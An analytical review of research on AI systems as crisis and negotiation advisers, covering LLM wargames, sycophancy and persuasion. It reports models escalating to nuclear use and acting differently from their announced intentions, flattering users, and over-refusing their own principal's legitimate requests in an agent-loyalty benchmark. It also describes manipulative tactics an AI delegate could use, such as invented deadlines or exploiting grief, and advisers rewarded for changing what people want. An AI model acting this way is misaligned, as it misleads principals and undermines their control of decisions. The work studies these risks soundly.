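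Evidence on whether experienced people make these errors is mixed. Professional financial analysts were as overconfident about their own field as students were. Loss aversion seems easier to unlearn, since experienced sports memorabilia traders showed little of it. People also show little loss aversion about goods they hold only to trade, so a government that captured a hill as a bargaining chip may give it up more easily than one that has come to see it as part of its homeland. Culture may matter too, as one study found much less unrealistic optimism among Japanese than among Canadians, but none of these findings shows how a prime minister behaves in a crisis.

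Leaders rarely decide alone, but their colleagues may not correct their biases. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022) report three large experiments on reactive devaluation (valuing an offer less because an adversary made it), the tendency to assume that harm was intended, and risk-taking to avoid losses. Groups were as biased as individuals, whether they decided together or had a leader. Co-author Carly Wayne said in Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022) that the work challenges the idea of groups as "a panacea for improving decision-making". An AI adviser added to a group will help only if it does not share the other members' errors.

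### What AI models do when they run a crisis

Researchers have tested this by having models play the leaders. Rivera and colleagues (2024) gave five models the roles of invented nations. Over 14 simulated days, the models responded to one another by choosing from 27 actions, which ranged from negotiating to starting a war (*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, 2025). All of them were prone to sudden escalation, occasionally to nuclear weapons, and the researchers found no pattern that would have predicted it. A version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human feedback chose the most severe actions. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a wargame between the United States and China. However, *Managing Escalation* repeated Rivera's wargame with two simple changes that needed no technical skill,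 and the models escalated much less.

Those models are now old, but newer ones have also escalated. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, with each model leading a nuclear superpower. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

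| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from a rule that imitated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's choice with a more violent one. Gemini chose its one all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. It lost every game without a deadline and won 75% of those with one.

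Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them. The most accommodating move any model made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. Payne suggests that training may have made concession harder to learn than escalation, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. Another possible reason is that every contest ended with a winner and a loser, so a model had little to gain from a compromise that left both sides better off.

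The models also made some of the mistakes on Kahneman and Renshon's list. In one game, Claude was close to victory on the second-to-last turn and wrote that its opponent's "resolve may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won. In another, Claude repeatedly did more than it had announced. GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor self-control, but Payne thinks it was a deliberate strategy. An adviser that makes these mistakes could reinforce a minister's overconfidence or her misreading of an enemy.

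*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to advice. Experts in international relations wrote 151 short scenarios, and eight models chose from a fixed list of actions to recommend for a named country. In the 76 crisis scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these answers recommended threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

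The rates in these two experiments differ mainly because the tasks differ. Payne's models could escalate over many turns against a rival that was also escalating, whereas Jensen's answered one question at a time. Neither experiment gave people the same choices, so neither shows that the models are more hawkish than ministers would be.

The benchmark's results on compromise are more encouraging than they first look, because models that seemed to reject agreement may have been objecting to having to choose between full cooperation and none. GLM and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to cooperate with arms-control agreements in about 70% of their answers. But when Jensen and colleagues repeated a small sample of the questions with "none of the above" as an added option, the models picked it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers and proposed conditional cooperation all 14 times.

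The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear option in others. An official who wanted support for a nuclear threat could therefore often get it by asking again.

### How people use advice from an AI

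A model's own choices are weak evidence of what the decision-makers it advises will do. Most nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so an AI's effect on war and peace will depend largely on how people treat its advice. They might follow it too readily (automation bias) or reject it when it is right (algorithm aversion).

Ignoring correct advice from a machine can be as deadly as following bad advice. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's computer system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew were under extreme stress and trusted their own mistaken judgement.

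Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university. Each participant had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An adviser then gave an opinion, randomly right or wrong, and participants could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

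Cadets changed their answers about half as often as the public did. They switched at almost the same rate whether the adviser was an AI (6.5%) or a human (6.1%), but nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser was well tested (8.5% against 4.6%). Testing made no such difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated and suggest that military education may be the reason.

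There are other explanations. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, so they had less reason to change their minds than the public, who identified 52%, barely better than guessing. The public also took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, while the cadets took it in 2025.

This is evidence that trained people don't necessarily just obey a machine, but it is weaker evidence about decisions on war. The cadets were judging whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, which has a definite answer, and they had a guide to check against. A president who asks whether an enemy will honour a ceasefire can't look up the answer, and no developer can honestly tell her how often its AI has been right about that particular enemy.

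### Advice that tells people they are right

The adviser in the aircraft experiment sometimes contradicted the participant, but real chatbots often tell users what they want to hear, a tendency called sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured it in 11 models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. On average, the models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Reddit users had judged all 2,000 posters to be at fault, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases. In one example quoted by The Decoder, a user asked about leaving rubbish hanging on a tree in a park that had no bins, and GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable".

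Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI in eight rounds of chat. The researchers had set the AI to either approve or disapprove of what the participant had done.

In the live chats, people who talked to the approving AI rated themselves about 1 point more "in the right" on a 7-point scale. Their willingness to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour, was about half a point (10%) lower. The reductions were larger in the imagined quarrels, at 28% and 21%. When participants wrote to the other person, half of those who had read approving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had read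 critical ones.

The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view, which may explain their effect. Telling people that a reply came from an AI did not weaken its effect, although they trusted a human adviser more. The effect was stronger among people who thought the adviser was objective. A government that bought an AI because it seemed more neutral than its own officials might therefore be more susceptible to its flattery.

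The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no group that received neutral advice or none, so they can't show whether flattery made people more stubborn, criticism made them more conciliatory, or both. If criticism accounts for part of the difference, honest advisers could make people more willing to compromise. Cheng and colleagues also measured what people said they would do about everyday quarrels. Their results may not apply to ministers, because ministers have staff who can contradict the AI, and agreeing to a ceasefire means giving up much more than apologizing to a friend does.

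### Why training on approval could produce flattery

Developers commonly train chatbots on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores higher. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree with its users.

Training can turn raters' slight preference for flattery into a strong habit in a chatbot. Suppose that raters choose a flattering answer over a critical one 55% of the time. The usual scoring method then gives the flattering answer a score higher by the natural logarithm of 55/45, or about 0.2. In an idealised version of the training, the odds of giving the flattering answer rise by a factor of e^(0.2/β), where β sets how strongly the developer penalises changes to the original model. If β is 0.05, the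 factor is about 55, and a chatbot that began by giving each answer half the time would end up flattering users about 98% of the time.

Cheng and colleagues found the preference for flattery that this explanation depends on. Participants rated flattering answers 9 to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to use the same source again. Cheng and colleagues argue that training has probably already pushed models towards appeasement, but they did not test this by training a model. Developers can also train models to be less flattering, for instance by using raters who reward useful criticism. Training on raters' approval is not always bad for peace, since the most violent model in Rivera's wargame was the one without it. Such training may make a model less aggressive when it makes its own decisions, but also more likely to agree with an aggressive client.

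### Which errors could an adviser correct?

An AI should be most useful where a leader has made a mistake about probability. Before Israel returned the Sinai peninsula to Egypt under the Camp David Accords of 1978, Israeli hawks argued that the territory would be vital in a war. Kahneman and Renshon say this argument sounded stronger than it was because it took the war for granted. Suppose Israel would have a 20% chance of losing a war if it kept the Sinai and a 35% chance if it did not. Keeping it would be safer if war were certain. But if the chance of war is 40% without a treaty and 10% with one, the overall risk of defeat is 8% if Israel keeps the Sinai and 3.5% if it gives it up. An AI can do this calculation and show how the result changes if the treaty reduces the chance of war by less than its supporters hope.

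In principle, AI advice could also reduce overconfidence. An adviser could tell a general how often armies in his position have won, just as it could tell an entrepreneur that two in three small businesses fail. The general may not listen, because people resist information that conflicts with their good opinion of themselves. The adviser also needs a record of accurate forecasts, which would take time to build because wars are rare and differ so much from one another.

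Reading hostility into an enemy's acts is harder to correct. Students who had learned about the attribution error still made it, so a warning from an AI would probably do little. Asking people to think harder may backfire. In one computer game, players who spent several minutes imagining the other players' motives and strategies became more suspicious of them, and research on this kind of brooding found that it also made people surer of their mistaken judgements. An AI that helped a minister speculate about an enemy for hours could have the same effect. It might do better to give her facts she lacks, such as the domestic pressures on the enemy's government or how her own troop movements look to the other side, though some of these facts could support a more hawkish policy.

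Loss aversion may not be an error. The student who wanted $7.12 for a mug knew what the mug was. An adviser can point out that the other side feels its concessions just as keenly, or describe a deal's gains as well as its losses. But if the leader still finds the loss of a province twice as painful as an equal gain is pleasant, she has not made a mistake that better information would fix.

Decision-makers also shape the advice by how they describe the problem. When Jensen and colleagues added that the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike, three of the eight models recommended nuclear options significantly more often, by 4 to 8 percentage points, and none did so significantly less often. A frightened president will describe a crisis in frightening terms, which will make some models more likely to recommend nuclear options.

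Flattery could encourage a dove as easily as a hawk. An AI might tell a minister who is sure a rival can be trusted that she is wise to disarm. But in a dispute each side usually believes it is in the right, so two flattering advisers would tend to push their clients apart. In the example of A and B, each side overrated its chance of winning by 5 percentage points, and 10 units of bargaining range remained. If flattery from her AI led each leader to overrate her chance by another 6 points, there would be no deal that both preferred to war.

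## May an AI that serves its principal argue for compromise?

An adviser that doesn't flatter its client will sometimes have to tell her she is wrong. In the river negotiation, the downstream cabinet's AI delegate might conclude that the cabinet should accept less water than it has demanded. If the delegate argued for that, the ministers might reasonably wonder whether it was still on their side.

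The answer depends partly on whether the argument is about the facts or about what the principal wants. Suppose the water minister refuses a guarantee of 90% of the present summer flow because she expects to get 95% by holding out. The delegate has good evidence that without a treaty the upstream state will fill its dam anyway and leave her about 70%. Telling her this is part of the delegate's job, because she wants water and would get less by refusing. But suppose she knows all this and refuses because she does not want to be the minister who signed away the river. If the delegate argues that her pride is not worth a fifth of the flow, it is asking her to want something else. The definition of an intent-aligned AI does not settle whether it may do that.

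These two kinds of argument are hard to separate. The minister wants water, dignity, peace and re-election, and has probably never ranked them. By asking whether she would still refuse if that meant losing 2,000 farms, the delegate learns something about her preferences and may also change them.

### Four ways to influence a minister

Suppose the upstream state offers 90% of the flow plus cheap electricity, and the minister has told her delegate to accept nothing below 95%.

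The delegate informs her when it reports the offer, the chance of a better one and what her farms would receive without a treaty. Even this report can influence her, since opening with the last drought will feel different from opening with the electricity price.

The delegate advises its principal not to refuse, explaining why 90% with electricity looks better than no treaty, given what she has said she wants. She knows this is a recommendation and can ask for the case against it. If she still says no, the delegate returns to the talks and asks for 95%.

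The AI persuades its principal when it sets out to change her answer and chooses its words by what will move her. It might raise the subject again the next morning and, because the statistics had no effect, tell her about a farmer whose well ran dry. Everything it tells her may be true and relevant, but it is now trying to get a particular decision from her, which an adviser who only wants her to decide well does not need to do.

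The delegate manipulates her when it gets her signature by bypassing her judgement. It could invent a midnight deadline, leave out a hydrologist's doubts about the gauge, or hold the text back until she has been awake for 30 hours. If it has learned that she gives in whenever someone mentions her late father, who farmed in the valley, it could also manipulate her by saying something true about him just before she decides.

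A useful check on a method of persuasion is whether it would still work if the delegate explained it to the principal. The delegate could probably still persuade her after saying "I'm telling you about this farmer because the figures seemed abstract," but it could not after saying "I waited until you were too tired to object." The check catches tricks that depend on secrecy, but it can't show that open persuasion is harmless, because messages can persuade people who know that an AI wrote them.

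### What developers want from their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The first version, in 2024, listed "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the defaults. By February 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the aim was to help users make their own best decisions without steering them towards an agenda.

The version of 29 October 2026 gives models more room to disagree. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage on people who might regret a choice, such as sending an angry email. GPT may point out what they have overlooked and help them reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. The delegate could tell the minister that she will probably regret refusing 90%, but it could not accept 90% for her merely because it expected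 her to change her mind.

Limits on an agent's authority support the same conclusion. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, since September 2025 an agent may act only within a scope agreed with the user, like a consultant under contract. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the new version, in which a model booking a business trip to London has a budget of $4,000 and 24 hours. It may not exceed either limit, even if that would serve the user's interests. The minister's 95% is the same kind of limit.

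OpenAI also wants its models to be objective by default. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer one from what it thinks the user wants to hear. In Clubic's example, a user who has described himself as a committed Democrat still gets both sides' arguments about a Supreme Court decision. By the same rule, a hawkish minister who asks about a treaty should still hear the case for signing it. However, the officials who set up a ministry's system could ask for a hawkish or dovish slant, and the minister might not know.

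A GPT delegate should not press for peace simply because peace would be good for the world. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue independently, because people should keep their autonomy. The models still have to consider the foreseeable harm of their own actions, so a delegate could advise its principal that a refusal might lead to deaths, but it should not campaign for the treaty.

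Anthropic relies more on character than on rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes the values that the company wants its Claude models to have. The document allows Claude to influence people through evidence, sound arguments, and accurate and relevant appeals to emotion or self-interest, but not by exploiting psychological weaknesses. It holds Claude to a stricter standard of honesty than people usually set themselves because Claude's position and influence differ from any human's, a reason that Mowshowitz quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. An ambassador biased towards settlement influences one government, but a model with the same bias could influence dozens at once.

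Anthropic wants Claude to give frank advice and to treat users as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them" (quoted in The Decoder). It also wants Claude to be wary of promoting its own views and generally not to volunteer opinions on divisive political questions. That restraint makes sense for a chatbot with millions of users who ask about a disputed border, but less so for an AI delegate advising a minister on that border. The minister may have to ask for its opinion explicitly.

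Both companies also limit what a loyal agent may do to outsiders. Clubic describes a model that a user has told to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means. The model learns that the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers, but it may not invent a death in the family. It has to admit failure and ask whether the user will pay. Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. A delegate that cannot lie to reach 95% will have to return with bad news more often, and the minister will then need its advice about what to do.

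These documents describe what developers are aiming for. OpenAI concedes that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, and *SpecEval* (2025) found significant gaps between developers' specifications and their models' behaviour. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with difficult cases. The angry email is an easy case because most people know they will regret sending it, but whether a minister will regret refusing a treaty depends on events that nobody can foresee.

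### What a lawyer owes a client

Lawyers have long faced this problem. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which nearly every US state has adopted in some form, the client decides whether to settle a civil case. The lawyer must promptly tell the client about any settlement offer, unless the client has already made clear that she would accept or reject it. The lawyer must also give candid advice, even if the client will not like it, and may raise moral, economic, social and political considerations as well as legal ones.

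A lawyer who thinks a client is refusing a good offer out of spite can therefore tell her so without being disloyal. The lawyer can also give advice unasked if that seems to be in the client's interest, but has no duty to keep giving advice she has said she doesn't want. If they disagree fundamentally, the lawyer may withdraw. A lawyer for an organisation represents the organisation, not the person giving the instructions, and may sometimes have to take a serious problem to a higher authority within it. A state's delegate could have a similar duty to tell the cabinet if the president hid an offer from it.

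The comparison also shows why a client might distrust advice to settle. Suppose a lawyer who takes a third of the proceeds can settle now for $90,000, or work another 190 hours for a trial worth $150,000 on average. Going to trial would raise the client's share from $60,000 to $100,000, but the lawyer would earn only $20,000 more, or about $105 an hour. A lawyer who can earn $300 an hour elsewhere has a reason to recommend settling. A company that charged for each agreement its AI reached would have the same conflict of interest, and its customers could not easily detect a small bias towards agreement.

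Bar associations can punish a lawyer who gives dishonest advice, and the lawyer has a reputation to protect. An AI delegate has no licence to lose, and its client can rewrite its instructions. But Anthropic's standard on bluffing is stricter than the bar's. A lawyer may usually tell the other side that a client won't accept less than 95% when she would accept 90%, because the rules don't ordinarily treat such claims as statements of material fact. A Claude delegate could keep its client's true minimum secret, but Askell and colleagues want it not to lie, even to people it doesn't work for.

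### Arguing at home while holding firm abroad

A delegate that argues for 90% in cabinet still has to ask for 95% in the negotiation. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tests part of this ability by giving agents private instructions from a principal and having a simulated counterparty probe, flatter and pressure them. In one example, a seller wants $15,000 for a car, would accept $12,000, and has told her agent to reveal neither her minimum nor her eagerness to sell. A bad agent tells the buyer that she would go as low as $12,000, then agrees to $11,500 when the buyer threatens to leave, and adds that she seems "pretty motivated".

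Li and Shi scored 13 models on 36 main test items. Nine failed in at most 19.5% of their runs. Three failed in more than half, mostly because they refused their own principal's legitimate requests, such as summarizing her notes. On 24 new items, the better nine leaked something they should have kept secret in 18% of runs. The three overcautious models leaked in only 1% but refused legitimate requests in 82%. Written rules and further training reduced one kind of failure but increased the other.

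The items were few, and language models played the counterparties' judges as well as the agents. Li also works for Pine AI, which sells agents that dispute bills for customers, so he has a commercial interest in the problem. Newer models may do better. Even so, the results suggest how a delegate's private advice to its minister could weaken her position in the negotiation. A delegate that has spent the morning urging her to accept 90% might sound hopeful to her adversary and so reveal that she is wavering. Li and Shi trace such failures to sycophancy, because an agent that defers to whoever is talking to it will give in to the counterparty. If they are right, the same habit could lead a delegate to agree with its minister and later with her adversary.

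### When an adviser can change what its client wants

Training an AI to satisfy people can also reward it for persuading them to want different things. President A values not conceding at 25 units, so a deal that gives her country 65 units is worth only 40 to her, and she prefers war, which is worth 50. Suppose training rewards her AI adviser for how satisfied she is at the end. No deal that B would accept would satisfy her more than war. But if the adviser can persuade her to value not conceding at only 10, the same deal is worth 55 to her, and the adviser's score rises even though the terms have not improved.

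An adviser that aimed at her final satisfaction would have no particular reason to favor peace. If it could instead persuade her that fighting would bring glory worth 10 units, she would value war at 60, more than the deal. The easiest way to satisfy her may be to teach her to enjoy whatever was going to happen anyway.

Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, an AI's actions can change a person's reward function, a formula that scores outcomes by how much the person wants them. They showed that training methods designed for fixed preferences may reward an AI for influencing people in ways they would not want. They also compared eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences change, and found that each either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious.

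The president's case shows why it is hard to avoid both faults. An adviser that has to serve the preferences she began with must never soften them, even if she formed them that morning after watching an angry broadcast, while one that has to serve the preferences she ends with may give her any preferences it likes. A rule that allows influence only when both the earlier and the later president approve of the result would forbid the 65-unit deal, because she first rated it at 40. It would also forbid the conversation that changed her mind, even though she might have been grateful for it for the rest of her life. Carroll and colleagues found that shortening the period over which an AI plans can partly reduce unwanted influence, since the AI gains less by changing what people will want later, but a treaty delegate has to plan over months.

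*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI should be aligned with standards suited to its social role rather than with preferences, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards. A good adviser's role includes disagreeing with its principal, so this view makes it easier to justify an AI arguing for compromise. It also raises the question of who should write the standards for a state's delegate. The treaty will affect the upstream state's farmers too, but no downstream cabinet would let them help define its adviser's duties.

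### Would she approve of how it argued?

A natural compromise is to let an AI argue only in ways that the principal would endorse on reflection. This standard covers the AI's methods as well as the outcome, so it rules out most of the tricks that people resent. For example, a minister who rushed to meet a midnight deadline would be furious to learn that it was false, even if she were glad to have signed the agreement.

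The test fails if persuasion can itself produce the endorsement. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church. In 1890, after intense pressure from the US government, the church's president announced that God had forbidden new plural marriages. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, but their approval of the change does not show that the pressure was legitimate. Similarly, a minister whom an AI adviser has worn down over six months may sincerely approve of everything it did.

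Some people would also endorse being deceived. A president whose AI adviser tricked her into a peace that saved 100,000 lives might decide, after long reflection, that she was glad it had lied. If the endorsement test were the only rule, an adviser that foresaw this could lie. The ban on deception therefore needs to hold whatever the adviser predicts, and the endorsement test can then apply to honest methods.

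The adviser would also have to predict what she would endorse, and it would be judging its own conduct. It can avoid much of this by asking her before the talks. The cabinet could tell its delegate to state any disagreement once, to raise it again only if the facts change, to present the best case against its own recommendation, and to keep a record that ministers can read. The cabinet could even instruct it to argue for settlement as hard as it honestly can, in which case the principal would have authorized its persuasion. But a leader who refuses to hear such arguments during the talks would probably not have asked for them beforehand.

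### Leaders choose their advisers

Forethought notes that politicians tend to pick advisers who share their outlook. An AI that argues too much may therefore soon be replaced. Suppose a minister asks her AI adviser 100 questions a year, and each time it contradicts her there is a 2% chance that she replaces it. An adviser that contradicts her 30 times a year has a 55% chance of lasting one year and a 16% chance of lasting three. If it contradicts her only five times a year, those chances rise to 90% and 74%. In experiments, people were also more willing to return to an AI that had flattered them. The minister can also keep the same adviser and tell it to stop mentioning the treaty.

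A leader can have a reason besides vanity to choose a quiet adviser. Suppose the leaders of A and B each value not conceding at 15 units. A's president then needs at least 65, B's leader will let her have at most 55, and they fight. If only her adviser persuades its client to stop caring about concessions, A can accept 50, and an even split of the range from 50 to 55 gives it 52.5. If both advisers succeed, the range runs from 50 to 70 and A gets 60. She does better than war in both cases, but her country gets 7.5 units less if only she softens than if both leaders do. She might reasonably prefer an adviser that doesn't try to soften her until she knows what her rival's adviser is doing.

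Leaders have some reason to keep a candid adviser, because bad advice can lose wars and elections. But they learn slowly from such failures. A minister who refuses a treaty may wait ten years to find out whether she was wrong, and even then she can blame the enemy.

If every leading developer required its models to report each offer, avoid flattery and disagree openly, a minister would gain little by switching developers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents already overlap on much of this, but a government doesn't have to use either company's models. Li and Shi trained small open models, which anyone can download and modify, to imitate a larger model that followed their rules on loyalty. A ministry could use similar methods to make an adviser that never contradicts the minister.

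Professional duties would go further, because a regulator or court could enforce them. A delegate might have to warn its principal once if a refusal seemed to defeat her stated aims, and then obey. If every adviser had to do this, she would have less reason to take the warning as disloyalty. But few regulators could inspect a head of state's classified system. An opposition party could also use a record of the warning to show that a president had rejected peace against advice, and a president who feared this might avoid asking for advice. Lawyers handle this problem by keeping clients' conversations confidential. A state's adviser could do the same for the cabinet as a whole, though a president might still hide the warning from her ministers.

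Two adversaries could also agree to use the same adviser, with the same instructions and separate confidential conversations. Each would then know that the other was hearing equally strong arguments, so neither would have to worry about being the only one to soften. But each would have to trust the system with secrets it was keeping from the other, and even the better models in Li and Shi's tests leaked in about one run in six on new items. American lawyers may not represent opposing sides in the same lawsuit, partly because no one can argue wholeheartedly for both. The leaders most willing to share an adviser with an enemy probably also have the least need for one that argues for compromise. Even if rivals agreed on an adviser when relations were calm, a later president could stop listening to it.

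## Does talking with an AI narrow entrenched disagreement?

People who spend a few minutes arguing with an AI about something they firmly believe often become less sure of it. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on conspiracy theories. Many psychologists had thought that evidence could do little to change these beliefs, because holding them seemed to give people benefits such as a sense of control or membership of a group. If the psychologists were wrong, evidence might also weaken the suspicions that keep a conflict going, which can look just as hard to change.

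### Arguing with believers

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and give their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed each answer into a single statement, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Those who believed their theory then talked with the same model for about eight minutes. For some, the researchers gave the model the participant's evidence at the start and told it to argue against the theory. The others discussed an unrelated topic.

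In the first experiment, belief fell 16.8 points more among people who had discussed their theory than among those who had not. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. After the first experiment's conversations, 27% of believers rated their theory below 50, compared with 2% of the control group. Belief had not risen significantly when the researchers contacted participants again after ten days and after two months. The effect was only about 6 points among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world. These participants are probably the most like committed parties to a conflict.

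These figures come from the original paper, which has since needed correcting. In 2026 *Science* published an expression of concern after the researchers reported their own mistakes. Phelan writes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that they had not applied their screening rules as the paper described, and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. In September Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses instead of 2,190. They still report that belief fell by about 20% and that the drop lasted two months. Stronger evidence than this reanalysis comes from the political scientist Brendan Nyhan, who told Retraction Watch in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own.

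### Which part of the conversation did the work?

The AI might have succeeded because it seemed neutral, was polite, wrote a lot, or gave good evidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand tried to separate these explanations in *Just the Facts* (2026) by removing one feature at a time. The 1,290 participants in their first experiment began with an average belief of about 82.

| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
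|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 |
| Told the AI to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
| Told the AI to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last change clearly weakened the effect. Without evidence, the AI still said that the theory was false, but it relied much more on stories and appeals to consider the harm such theories do. These methods had little effect here, though people often recommend them for reaching the other side in a conflict. A story might work better coming from a person who has suffered than from a machine.

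The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more, so it may have missed a smaller effect of neutrality or friendliness. In a second experiment with 903 people and a newer model, GPT-5.2, belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation and by 1.4 points in a control group. A single message written for the individual participant lowered belief by 11.8 points, so most of the effect did not require a conversation.

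The AI was not detectably less effective for participants who had heard many counterarguments before, or for those whose friends and family shared the belief, which is encouraging for people with entrenched views. However, it worked less well for people who thought the counterarguments they had already heard were weak, and many partisans in a long conflict would say the same of the other side's arguments.

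Research on older debunking methods also supports using specific evidence. An analysis covering 28,000 people, summarised in PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work best*, found that checking details such as dates and numbers worked better than encouraging general scepticism. Giving people another explanation of the event also helped. The effects were larger when the arguments addressed the same beliefs researchers later measured, so a message about one false belief may do little to change related ones.

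Specific evidence could correct many false beliefs in a conflict, such as Jewish Israelis' low estimate of Palestinian support for negotiations. An AI could show a sceptic the polls, explain how the pollsters chose their sample and answer objections one by one. But some beliefs in a conflict are predictions, whereas a conspiracy theory is usually a claim about the past with a large body of published evidence against it. When Greek Cypriots doubted that Turkey would withdraw its troops, for example, no historical record could have proved them wrong.

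### Harder topics and fresh events

The effect is smaller when less is known about an event. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments within days of the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Talking with the AI lowered belief in the conspiracy theories participants believed by about 7 points compared with a conversation on another subject, and by about 6 points compared with a list of the known facts. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the AI argued less from evidence and more often urged people to wait for it.

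Similar conversations could be useful in the days after an explosion in a war zone, when each side blames the other. But believing less in a plot did not change participants' support for political violence, which was already low. Results were also mixed on whether the effect extended to beliefs about other events. Two months after the Trump experiment, participants who had argued with the AI were less likely to suspect a cover-up of a second attempt on his life. In the follow-up to the Kirk experiment, Costello and colleagues found no such effect on beliefs about a shooting at a church in Michigan.

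In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) studied theories about COVID-19, which they expected to matter more to people than theories about the assassination of President Kennedy. Talking with the AI reduced belief by about 8 points more than a control conversation did. The effect was nearly twice as large when participants thought they were talking to a person, whereas *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, with 955 participants, reports no significant difference between conversations labeled as human and as AI. Ballot and colleagues offer one possible explanation, that people have become warier of chatbots. If so, the early results may overstate how much an AI could change beliefs today when people know it is an AI.

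Changing a belief about a group can also change how people feel about that group. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 people who believed such theories and had an AI argue with some of them. Belief fell among those who argued with the AI, and those who had begun with an unfavourable view of Jews came to view Jews more favourably. Such an unfavourable view is closer to the hostility that divides parties to a conflict. But the participants were not at war with Jews, and they could think better of them without giving anything up. A villager who has lost relatives to the other side's army may have reasons for hostility that are not mistakes.

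### Drafting a statement that a group can share

An AI can also help people who disagree look for common ground without taking a side. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system that Tessler and colleagues built for this at Google DeepMind. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought people should settle public questions by giving one another reasons.

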